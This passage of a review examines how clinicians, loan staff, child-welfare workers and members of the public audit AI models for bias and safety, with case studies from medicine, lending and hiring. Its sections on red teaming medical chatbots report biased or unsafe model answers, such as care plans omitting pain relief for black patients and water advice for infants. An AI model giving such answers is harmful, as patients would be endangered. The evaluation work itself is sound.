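*I think this is fair*, a related study by Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), suggests that the choice of research question can hide such views. It asked people to choose the features that mattered for fairness in credit rating, match each with a metric and set the largest gap they would accept. They looked far beyond legally protected features, tailored metrics to the context and set stricter limits than AI experts typically do.

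The researchers recruited 30 people but analysed the answers of only 26, leaving out four who judged fairness by affordability. They also left out some answers from three others who wanted to keep certain features out of the model. This was reasonable in a study of outcomes, but it removed the people whose idea of fairness was closest to that of the Italian loan officers.

### Community auditors

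In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) recruited 110 members of the public online to act as auditors of government systems. Each person assessed up to three of 13 systems, one of which allocates public housing. For each system, they rated the risk of a mistake from 1 to 5, named groups that the system might harm, and said whom its designers should focus on protecting.

The ratings varied by system, averaging 4.33 for detecting immigration fraud and 3.20 for optimising renewable energy production. Jackson and colleagues report that the ratings agreed with expert assessments of severity, but the experts were the researchers themselves. They also found that people often recognised a possible harm to a group without prioritising that group. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because choosing the most important group means passing over others.

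These auditors read descriptions and saw no real data or errors, so they could suggest what to check but could not find a fault in a working model. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients was in a similar position. The auditors had also seen sample answers from a fictional social worker, which may have influenced their own.

Their general opinions were not very stable either. Ninety per cent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but about half agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those things. At least 39% must therefore have agreed with both. An organisation that chose a fairness criterion from one survey question could easily get a different answer by rewording the question.

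### What professionals and affected people know

Of these studies, only the child welfare interviews put the same questions to people from a profession and to members of the public. Cheng and colleagues found little difference between the social work students and the parents, much as HR employees and job seekers had done about equally well with the FairAware dashboard. But 12 people are too few to show that the groups agree. Six of the eight students and two of the four parents supported equalized odds. Even if seven students and one parent had supported it, chance alone could produce a difference that large about one time in 15. The disagreements within each group are clearer than any difference between the groups.

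Professionals and affected people bring different knowledge. In the study where participants wrote their own criteria, one participant reported having been rejected in the past for being an immigrant and wanted to guard against bias by nationality or race. An applicant like this cannot see how the lender treated other applicants, whereas a loan officer sees many applications and knows the bank's rules.

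Affected people also have their own interests. One manager who took part in the EARN study admitted to caring more about other managers. The people in the credit studies may not represent those whom lenders treat worst. The researchers recruited them partly through university channels, and 12 of the 18 who wrote their own criteria had already had a loan approved.

A professional's beliefs can be hard to correct because the profession's decisions limit what its members see. If loan officers wrongly believe that foreign workers are bad borrowers and refuse them loans, the officers never see whether those applicants would have repaid. Social workers likewise see mainly the families that somebody has reported. A model trained on the same records may repeat the profession's mistakes, and its predictions will then look sensible to an expert who holds the same mistaken beliefs.

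Two remarks from the Italian workshops show how this could affect an audit. One loan officer noticed that the rejection rate was about ten points higher for foreign applicants and called the difference "not so small". Another saw that citizens were approved more often and called this "nothing unusual" because they usually earn more. Fleisher wants auditors to use this kind of background knowledge when interpreting a gap, and the explanation may be correct. But it could also excuse a bank that refused foreign applicants more often than citizens with the same income.

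The bank could check the second officer's explanation by comparing foreign applicants with citizens on similar incomes. If the ten-point gap shrank to eight points, income would explain only a small part of it. The explanation would still have been useful because it suggested what to compare, but accepting it without the check would have ended the audit too soon.

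## Audits by clinicians of medical models

Doctors who audit a medical model can start from a list of its mistakes and look for what the mistakes have in common, because a hospital can usually find out whether, for example, a patient had a broken hip. A bank, by contrast, rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Most audits by doctors are about safety, but they bear on fairness when the mistakes mainly affect one kind of patient, who may not belong to any group that a fairness test would compare.

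### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for such audits, based on one that Raji and colleagues designed for organisations auditing their own AI. Either the developers or the hospital can carry it out, but Liu and colleagues would prefer them to work together.

The auditors first write down what the model is for and how it should help patients. For a hip-fracture detector, the aim might be quicker surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. They then map the task by following a patient through the clinic and noting what happens before the model receives the data and what staff do with its result. This takes clinical knowledge, because an error matters less if a later check would catch it.

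From this map, the auditors list the ways the model could fail and score each one for severity, frequency and the chance that staff would notice in time. Engineers call this failure modes and effects analysis. The auditors use the scores only to set priorities. In the hip-fracture audit described below, severity and frequency each ran from 1 to 4. Multiplying them, as engineers usually do, gives a potentially fatal error that happens at most twice a year the same score as a harmless one that happens several times a day.

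Testing begins once the auditors have collected the data and any earlier evaluations. In exploratory error analysis, they review every known false positive and false negative, looking for recurring types of case and for errors that no doctor would make. Correctly classified cases are useful for comparison.

Subgroup testing compares a model's performance on different kinds of patient. Some groups are standard, such as those based on age, sex and ethnicity. Others depend on the task, and a clinician has to name them and often label the cases by hand. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest x-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.94 for x-rays that showed a chest drain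 and 0.77 for those that didn't. A drain treats a collapsed lung, so the model was best at finding patients whom doctors had already treated.

In adversarial testing, auditors change the input or collect unusually hard cases to see what misleads the model. DeGrave and colleagues found this way that the position of the patient's shoulders and the markers that show left and right could mislead a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest x-rays.

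Finally, the auditors decide what to do. They might retrain the model, move its cutoff, restrict its use or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues warn that excluding patients whom the model serves badly could leave those patients with worse care than everyone else. They also want auditors to confirm any subgroup finding in a large enough sample.

### A hip-fracture detector

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, applied the procedure to a model that detects hip fractures on x-rays. They tested it on 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without, all from emergency patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. It made ten errors, nine of them missed fractures and one a false alarm. Its AUC was higher than that of five radiologists who read the same images:

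| X-rays | Number | AUC, model | AUC, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Men | 160 | 0.996 | 0.979 |
| Women | 240 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| Patients under 40 | 53 | 0.993 | 0.970 |
| Patients over 80 | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Severely displaced fractures | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

The model's AUC hardly varied by age or sex. The team had no record of patients' race.

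A radiologist then reviewed all ten errors and noticed that abnormal bones appeared too often. The team went back through the 400 images and found six hips with either Paget's disease, which distorts the bone, or a severely deformed femoral head. The model was wrong about three of those six, compared with seven of the other 394. A comparison by age and sex would almost certainly have missed this. Even if all six hips had belonged to patients over 80, they would have been too few to stand out among the 225 in that group.

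The radiologist also found that the model had missed a fracture so displaced that a doctor would have spotted it easily. Comparing types of fracture did not reveal this error either, since the AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. One such error barely changes a statistic, but it matters to a doctor deciding how far to trust the model on cases that look easy.

The finding about abnormal bones rests on three errors in six cases, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The radiologist also picked out the group because of its errors, so 50% is probably too high. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that an audit is meant to discover possible problems and doesn't have to establish them statistically. That is a fair defence of the audit, but a hospital would need more cases to decide whether to exclude patients with Paget's disease. The 400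 images came from a set of 4,577, and if abnormal bones were as common in the rest, labelling those images would have found about 60 more cases.

Ordinary measurement revealed the most serious problem, without anyone having to inspect an image. On 81 x-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California, the model's AUC was still 0.980, but at the same cutoff its false negative rate rose from 4.5% to 25%. The team considered the model clinically unusable there without a new cutoff.

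The Stanford result also exposes a weakness in the table above. The AUC does not depend on the cutoff, so a model can have similar AUCs for men and women but miss a larger share of fractures in one group. Comparing false negative rates by sex, as equal opportunity requires, would have been a better test.

The audit was not independent. Oakden-Rayner had co-written both the audit procedure and the paper that introduced the model, Gale, Carneiro and colleagues' *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017). Someone who knows a model well may know where to look, but an outsider might have asked more about the patients the team left out. The model cannot read hips that contain metal from earlier surgery, so the researchers had removed 18,981 of the hospital's 69,344 hip images, or 27%. They acknowledge this limitation, but none of the comparisons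 by age, sex or fracture type covers those patients.

### Who finds bias in a chatbot's answers

People have to judge whether a chatbot's medical advice is biased, because bias can't be confirmed the way a surgeon can confirm a fracture. For *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) collected 17,099 such judgements, mainly about Google's medical language model, Med-PaLM 2. Most of the researchers worked at Google.

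They assembled seven sets of adversarial questions, meaning questions likely to draw out a biased answer:

| Set | Size | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased premises | 182 | Wrote queries containing prejudice, misinformation or typing errors |
| Health inequity in the US | 300 | Wrote well-meaning questions based on a list of possible harms |
| Known failures, by hand | 150 | Studied 121 answers that a physician had called biased, then wrote new questions |
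| Known failures, by model | 3,558 | Had Med-PaLM 2 vary the questions behind those 121 answers |
| Tropical diseases | 106 | Invented 52 patients in places where each disease is common |
| Paired questions, by hand | 123 pairs | Changed only the patient's identity or circumstances |
| Paired questions, by model | 200 pairs | Had Med-PaLM 2 do the same |

The third and fourth sets show one lasting use for expert inspection. Physicians noticed faults in particular answers, and the researchers turned those faults into questions that anyone can put to another model. Questions that people wrote generally produced more biased answers than questions that Med-PaLM 2 wrote.

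The raters were 11 physicians, 9 health-equity experts and 262 American consumers. The health-equity experts came from fields such as public health and social work, and five also had medical training. Raters could report several kinds of bias, including stereotypes, advice that is wrong for some groups, and failure to challenge a prejudiced question. The adversarial questions elicited more bias than ordinary health searches, as the researchers intended. The health-equity experts found bias in 12.6% of answers to the adversarial questions and 3.0% of answers to the ordinary searches.

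All three groups rated answers to one mixture of ordinary and adversarial questions, normally with at least three people from each group per answer:

| | Physicians | Health-equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that reported bias | 8% | 22% | 43% |
| Answers that a majority called biased, of 238 | 4 | 19 | 50 |
| Agreement within the group (alpha) | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The physicians reported bias 56 times, but a majority reported it for only four answers. Most of the reports therefore concerned answers that only one physician had flagged.

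The last row gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Two physicians gave the same verdict on an answer about 87% of the time, which sounds high. But they called so few answers biased that two people answering at random, at the same overall rate, would agree nearly as often:

0.078² + 0.922² = 0.856

The physicians' agreement exceeded chance by only 0.013 out of a possible 0.144, which gives an alpha of 0.09. Pfohl and colleagues also report a value of 0.74 for Randolph's kappa, which treats "biased" and "not biased" as equally likely by chance. Both figures are correct, but alpha is more informative here because it shows how little the physicians agreed about which answers were biased.

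Physicians sometimes report more bias than health-equity experts do. They reported it slightly more often across the seven adversarial sets (14.1% against 12.6%), and they also reported more of it in answers to ordinary health searches. Among consumers, people aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings and people over 65 in 22%, so a panel's findings depend heavily on whom the researchers recruit.

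Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether an answer on cancer deaths should mention unequal access to care. But experts also missed factual errors. Pfohl and colleagues included nine questions that Omiye and colleagues had written to test for racial myths in medicine. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between black and white patients, and only one of five physicians and one of five health-equity experts reported bias in that answer. Most raters also reported no bias in answers that recommended an outdated kidney function formula that adjusts the result for black patients.

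This is closer to a test with known faults than any of the experiments on professionals described earlier, and the experts did badly. They may have been hurried, since the median time per item was just over a minute and one physician rated 3,006 items. Even so, a majority vote would have rejected the two correct reports about skin thickness. When a report concerns a fact, it makes more sense to check the medical literature than to count votes.

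A patient's sex may properly change medical advice, whereas an applicant's sex should not change a loan decision. Raters therefore had to say whether the ideal answers to the two questions in each pair differed. Health-equity experts said they differed more often than physicians did. On the handwritten pairs, the health-equity experts agreed with one another no better than chance (alpha −0.07), while the physicians agreed somewhat more (0.28). An automatic test that swaps identities would count every change in the answer, and clinicians would have to judge which changes are wrong. These ratings suggest that a single clinician's opinion would not be enough.

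### Clinicians testing chatbots

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical staff, who wrote 376 prompts based on clinical work. Six medically trained reviewers then examined the answers:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with Internet | GPT-4o |
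|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate answers | 97 (26%) | 62 (16%) | 67 (18%) | 77 (20%) |
| Of these, biased | 30 | 20 | 22 | 29 |

In some of the prompts, participants changed only the patient's race, sex or name. A plan for a white patient who had fallen included pain relief, but the plan for a black patient did not. Advice on counselling stressed empathy for white patients, but for black patients it stressed careful records in case of a lawsuit. A clinician would recognise the problems in these answers at once, but a statistician would first need to know that pain relief belonged in the plan.

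Chang and colleagues also found that at least one later model failed to answer acceptably 81 (29%) of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered acceptably. This doesn't prove that the later models were worse at those tasks, since each prompt had three more chances to get a bad answer and a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on another try.

Patients' own questions are usually shorter and vaguer. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, put 222 of them to four chatbots, nearly always in late 2024. Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written an answer judged whether it was as good as a specialist's written reply:

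| | Problematic | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | not stated |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.0 and 3.1 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

Several of the unsafe answers would have suited most patients but endangered a few. When asked about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested giving a baby water or diluted juice, which can kill a young infant. Draelos and colleagues also criticise HealthBench, an automated benchmark from OpenAI, because it penalises an unsafe statement only if clinicians have already listed it as unsafe for that question, and no list can cover every piece of bad advice. This is a good argument for open-ended review, although only one physician judged each answer in their study.

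Companies have since replaced all of these models with more capable ones, so these percentages and the bias rates for Med-PaLM 2 no longer describe the chatbots that most patients use. More capable models are not necessarily less biased, however. In the red-teaming study, GPT-4o gave 20 fewer inappropriate answers than GPT-3.5, but only one fewer biased answer. Developers can easily put the old questions to each new model, but they still need people to judge the answers.

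Some clinicians now audit medical models during development. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a Chinese medical language model, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed tasks over two months, and the developers added about 10,000 adversarial questions. Nearly half of the physicians were in their first two years of residency, so "expert" covers a wide range of experience.

Tests in ordinary clinics show how a model performs in routine use, when nobody is trying to make it fail as red teamers do. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of an AI adviser in which an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that accompanied the adviser's most serious warnings. The panel judged 3.1% of the outputs somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and another 1.1% unsafe and inappropriate. It also considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions in those consultations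 unjustified. This is not the clinicians' usual error rate, because the sample included only consultations where the adviser had flagged a possible mistake. It still shows that experienced reviewers and working clinicians can disagree sharply about the same patients.

### Faults the auditors may have missed

These studies are not enough to estimate how often clinicians' audits succeed. An audit that finds something surprising makes a better paper than one that finds nothing, and a company that audits its own product may prefer to keep the result private. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues knew of no earlier published audit of a medical AI system. Their audit shows that examining a model's errors can reveal a weakness that comparisons by age and sex miss, but it is little evidence of whether another audit would succeed.

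The published audits also rarely record what the auditors overlooked. One radiologist reviewed the hip model's errors, and no second radiologist independently repeated the review to see whether the same pattern stood out. The skin-thickness answer suggests how much a second review could matter. If five experts worked independently and each had a one in five chance of noticing such a fault, all five would miss it about a third of the time.

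Reviewing errors also depends on having the right outcome. The hip-fracture labels were unusually good, because surgery had confirmed 91% of the fractures in the larger set. But if a model predicted health spending instead of health need, and did so perfectly, a doctor would have no errors to review. A clinician would have to catch that mismatch at the start of the audit, when the auditors write down what the model is for and can compare it with what the model predicts.

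## Field studies of child welfare, lending and hiring audits

Once an expert has found a fault in a model, somebody still has to act on it. Professional judgement has different amounts of power in three fields in the United States. At a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, staff can overrule a risk score in a single case. At banks, fair lending teams test models before use and advise the managers who decide whether to launch them. In New York City, employers who use hiring software must publish a group statistic, but the law doesn't require anyone who knows the job to interpret it.

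### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

Allegheny County introduced the hotline's score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. The first version used county records to predict whether someone would report a child again within two years, and whether the county would place the child in foster care in that time. Each prediction became a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score for any child in the report. A foster care score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could overrule it.

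Until December 2017, a software error set some of the tool's inputs to zero when they should have been higher. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with corrected ones to see how staff had responded to the mistakes:

| Displayed score | Corrected score | Share investigated |
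|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| Mandatory | Any | 66% |
| Mandatory | Not mandatory | 57% |

Staff investigated families with underestimated scores about twice as often as other families with similar displayed scores. The county was also more likely to accept these families for services after an investigation. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, it accepted more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

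Staff were less successful when a score was too high. They still investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. Below the highest scores, they did not clearly treat families with inflated scores differently from the rest.

The study is good evidence that professionals can make up for a faulty score, but not that they noticed the fault. Staff had heard the call and could read the county's own records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were wrong, so they could reach a sensible decision without suspecting the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected the error if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that staff did not detect it. The software kept producing bad scores for well over a year, and staff corrected many of them one at a time.

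Showing the inputs might also have led staff to trust the summary and stop reading the original records. Another concern is that these staff had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had done the job without them. Newer staff might still reject a wrong score, but a county that relies on its staff to catch errors should probably test this.

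### Racial disparities with and without the staff

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's decisions with a policy that the county never used: investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations. These are the corrected results, with the original gaps in the last column:

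| Share investigated | Black children | White children | Gap | Original gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 9 points |

The gap in investigation rates between black and white children was much smaller with the staff than it would have been under the tool alone. This is partly because the county would have investigated more children overall under the tool alone, 59% compared with 47%, but that difference explains only a little of the result. If the county had matched the staff's overall rate by investigating all the mandatory cases (32.5% of black children and 20.8% of white children) and a random 61% of the other children who scored 15 or more, the gap would still have been about 15.5 points.

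The first row of the table shows that staff had almost the same gap before the tool arrived, so they may have prevented the tool from adding to the disparity without reducing their own. They did not simply ignore the tool, though, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 71% of mandatory reports after its introduction, up from 58% of the reports that would have counted as mandatory before. The county introduced the tool for all its staff at once, shortly after a change in state reporting law, so the data cannot show how the tool itself affected the gap.

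The new data also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff who used it. The original paper reported accuracy of 51.0% for the tool and 46.5% for staff, while the corrected analysis found 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The accuracy measure was also doubtful. It counted an investigation as correct if someone soon reported the child again or the county placed the child in foster care within two years, even though an investigation can itself lead to foster care.

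### Why the staff disagreed with the tool

In July 2021, the researchers watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. The staff sometimes relied on facts that the score left out. One family scored 20, the maximum, partly because of a long history with public services. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have done no good.

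Nine of the 13 thought the tool overestimated the risk for families who used public services and underestimated it for others. A poor parent who sees a therapist through a public programme leaves a county record, but a richer parent who pays a private therapist does not. Because black families in the county had more contact with public services on average, correcting for this could reduce the racial gap even if staff never considered race. The county replied that receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores for 45% of families. A supervisor pointed out that other records that tend to accompany benefits could still raise a family's score.

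Five caseworkers also thought people report black families too readily. One described a white boy who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist in five years. The caseworker believed the dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was white.

Staff also objected that the tool predicted new reports, which may be unrelated to the first report or malicious, as when a divorced couple reported each other three times. This is a criticism of the proxy label, and group statistics could not have revealed the problem. The tool's designers had reached a similar view and stopped predicting new reports in 2018, although nothing suggests that the staff's criticism caused the change.

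Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether the disparity that staff removed was unfair. If more black children were in danger, a higher rate of investigation might be right, and closing the gap could leave some of them without help. The interviews also took place three years after the decisions they were supposed to explain, and by then the county had replaced the first version of the tool.

A tool can sometimes also make its users' decisions fairer. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The researchers suggest that a low score may have led workers to rely less on stereotypes about black families. The Allegheny findings therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that people always make a model's decisions fairer.

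### How banks review a credit model

American banks have specialists who examine whole models, unlike hotline staff, who judge one family at a time. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and lawyers distinguish two kinds. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact is using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group without enough business justification. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations about how banks test for both.

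Everyone interviewed at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team. The team usually begins by deciding how much testing a model needs. Models that approve loans or set interest rates get the most testing.

The team then reviews the model's variables. Reviewers ask whether each one has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, and check statistically whether it is a close stand-in for a protected characteristic. A former regulator said that lenders often sort variables into three lists:

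- Green variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.
- Yellow variables need further analysis.
- Red variables may not go into a model.

This is one of the few established procedures that let a person exclude a feature from a model based on their judgement of what it means. It resembles the Italian loan officers' request for a way to tell data scientists which features to leave out. But a variable that looks reasonable by itself can still cause trouble in combination with others, so the lists don't replace a test of the finished model.

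For that test, some lenders divide one group's approval rate by another's to get the adverse impact ratio. Others use the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If two groups average 680 and 640 and the standard deviation is 80, the difference is 0.5. One lawyer's institution instead compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered the model low risk if it did not make the disparity worse. That check is closer to calibration, and a model could pass it and still produce a very low adverse impact ratio.

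Lenders usually don't know their customers' race, except in mortgage lending, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of black applicants, but a fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other. If those errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, the lender will measure approval rates of 66% and 54%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

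### Searching for a less discriminatory model

When a team finds a disparity, it may search for a less discriminatory algorithm, a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap between groups. The usual method is to remove one variable at a time, retraining the model and checking the results each time. Several participants considered this method out of date. In a large model, many variables contain overlapping information, so the remaining variables can make up for the one removed.

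A few lenders build thousands of alternative models and choose the least discriminatory one whose performance falls within 1% or 2% of the original. Imagine a lender with these two options:

| | Original model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.800 | 0.795 |
| White applicants approved | 60% | 58% |
| Black applicants approved | 42% | 49% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The alternative's AUC is only 0.6% lower, so it would pass under a 1% tolerance. But the former regulator knew several companies that tolerated no loss of performance, and they would keep the original. One outside specialist had seen modellers reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of predictive power because the original scored 0.50. The specialist thought this unreasonable, because lenders let models in use deteriorate by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining them.

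Many banks also stop modellers from seeing racial data or fairness test results. The banks worry that using race to adjust a model, even to reduce a disparity, would count as disparate treatment. An engineer said that modellers whose work failed a test "would just be told to change the model", without learning what was wrong with it.

This separation may protect a bank in court, but it makes faults harder to correct. One institution compromised by giving its modellers a tool that estimated bias automatically without showing them racial data. It limited how often they could use the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out much of the hidden information. Other banks were starting to let the same team build a model and then test it for disparities.

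### Examiners and managers

Participants said that regulators' examinations did more than lawsuits to make banks do this work. Agencies such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can inspect a lender routinely, even if nobody has complained. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The lawyer's team searched for less discriminatory models and documented the search mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination.

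The examiners' expectations also limited the testing. An engineer said that lenders tested mainly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law covers other characteristics. Regulators also never specified how much disparity or loss of performance was acceptable. Some lenders used this freedom to try better methods, but others did very little. One lawyer's bank often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data because it was confident that it could justify the models.

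Business managers made the final decision. A fair lending team could recommend an alternative, but an executive could reject it as too expensive and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. The law allows a disparity if the lender can show a legitimate business need, so some teams spent their time justifying disparities instead of reducing them. An engineer said some lenders wanted "a credible performance" of a search for alternatives to show the regulator.

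Black and colleagues did not measure whether any of this made lending fairer. They interviewed nobody from smaller lenders, and compliance staff have reasons to describe their employers' procedures favourably. The interviews are reliable enough to show what kinds of review exist, but not how many unfair variables the reviewers catch or miss.

### The current rules on disparate impact in credit

Federal pressure on lenders has weakened since those interviews. In April 2026, the CFPB finalised a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. It took effect on 21 July. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its examinations and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

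Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) explains that lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, and under many state laws. It also advises lenders to look for variables that act as proxies for protected characteristics. Federal credit law therefore still provides a basis for reviewing variables, though it now provides much less basis for statistical comparisons of groups.

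The rule is being challenged in court and may not survive. Two fair housing and community groups and two companies sued in May 2026, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. On 29 October, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit by other groups. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact, but Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the current Court may well disagree.

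### New York City's hiring audits

American employment law relies much more on complaints than on routine inspections. New York City tried to add a regular check with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

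The main result is each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For tools that produce scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. They calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

Under the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally treated as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disparity that an employer may have to justify. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can report a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it would still risk a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

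Few employers seem to publish audits. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that has no covered software from one that has not disclosed it.

The city had the same difficulty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when employers did not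 disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a notice reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

### What an impact ratio leaves out

Even an accurate ratio can be misleading. Suppose a tool advances 95% of men and 80% of women. The impact ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the tool rejects women four times as often as men.

Combining different jobs can hide a disparity completely. The city's rules allow several employers to rely on one audit that pools their data, so an example like this is possible:

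| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Customer service | 40 of 100 (40%) | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 0.69 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 500 (24%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | 1.00 |

The tool selects women less often for both jobs, but the combined ratio is perfect because more women applied for the job with the higher selection rate. A recruiter would probably object to treating engineers and customer service staff as one group. A statistician with the separate figures would also find the problem, but a reader of the published audit might see only the last row.

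The audit also doesn't cover candidates' age or disability. It doesn't check whether the tool predicts job performance, an omission Narayanan has criticized in bias audits. An employer could ask an experienced recruiter about this, but doing so wouldn't change the published ratio.

### Authority, access and incentives

In Allegheny, the people with the most authority over individual cases had little authority over the model. They could keep a bad score from deciding what happened to a family, but the software error continued. Fair lending teams examine the model itself and can usually exclude a red variable, but they need a manager's agreement to replace a model because of its effect on a group. An auditor in New York calculates a ratio but cannot make the employer act on it. Amsterdam's Participation Council was in a similar position when it advised against Smart Check.

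Hotline staff did well when scores were too low because they could correct them using information that did not depend on the tool. Bank modellers know their model best but may not see which groups it disadvantages. An expert audit would work better if the same people could examine both the cases and the group results, though a bank would need legal advice on how to arrange this.

Regulators gave banks a reason to look for problems they might have preferred not to find. Hiring software gets much less scrutiny, and an employer that publishes a poor ratio may attract more attention than one that publishes nothing. The Joint Research Centre's interviews suggested that staff have their own incentives too, since professionals were reluctant to challenge their employer's guidelines.

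The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system's output and respond to anomalies. The Act originally applied this duty to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest. In *Better together?*, a legal analysis, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue that the Act only partly supports fairness because it lacks rules on how organisations should arrange oversight. An employer could appoint an overseer who understands every score without giving them group statistics or the power to have the model changed.

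## Using expert exploration to find problems and statistics to test them

In an audit, experts could read cases and form suspicions about whom the model treats badly, and statisticians could then test each suspicion on fresh data. Liu and colleagues' medical audit works roughly this way. The tests are necessary because suspicions are often wrong. About half of the suspicions that Johnson and colleagues could check were wrong.

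### One suspicion from start to finish

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will develop diabetes. A nurse reads the files of patients the model missed and notices that many contain little information. She knows that people who can't afford to see a doctor have few medical records, and suspects that the model treats missing information as a sign of good health.

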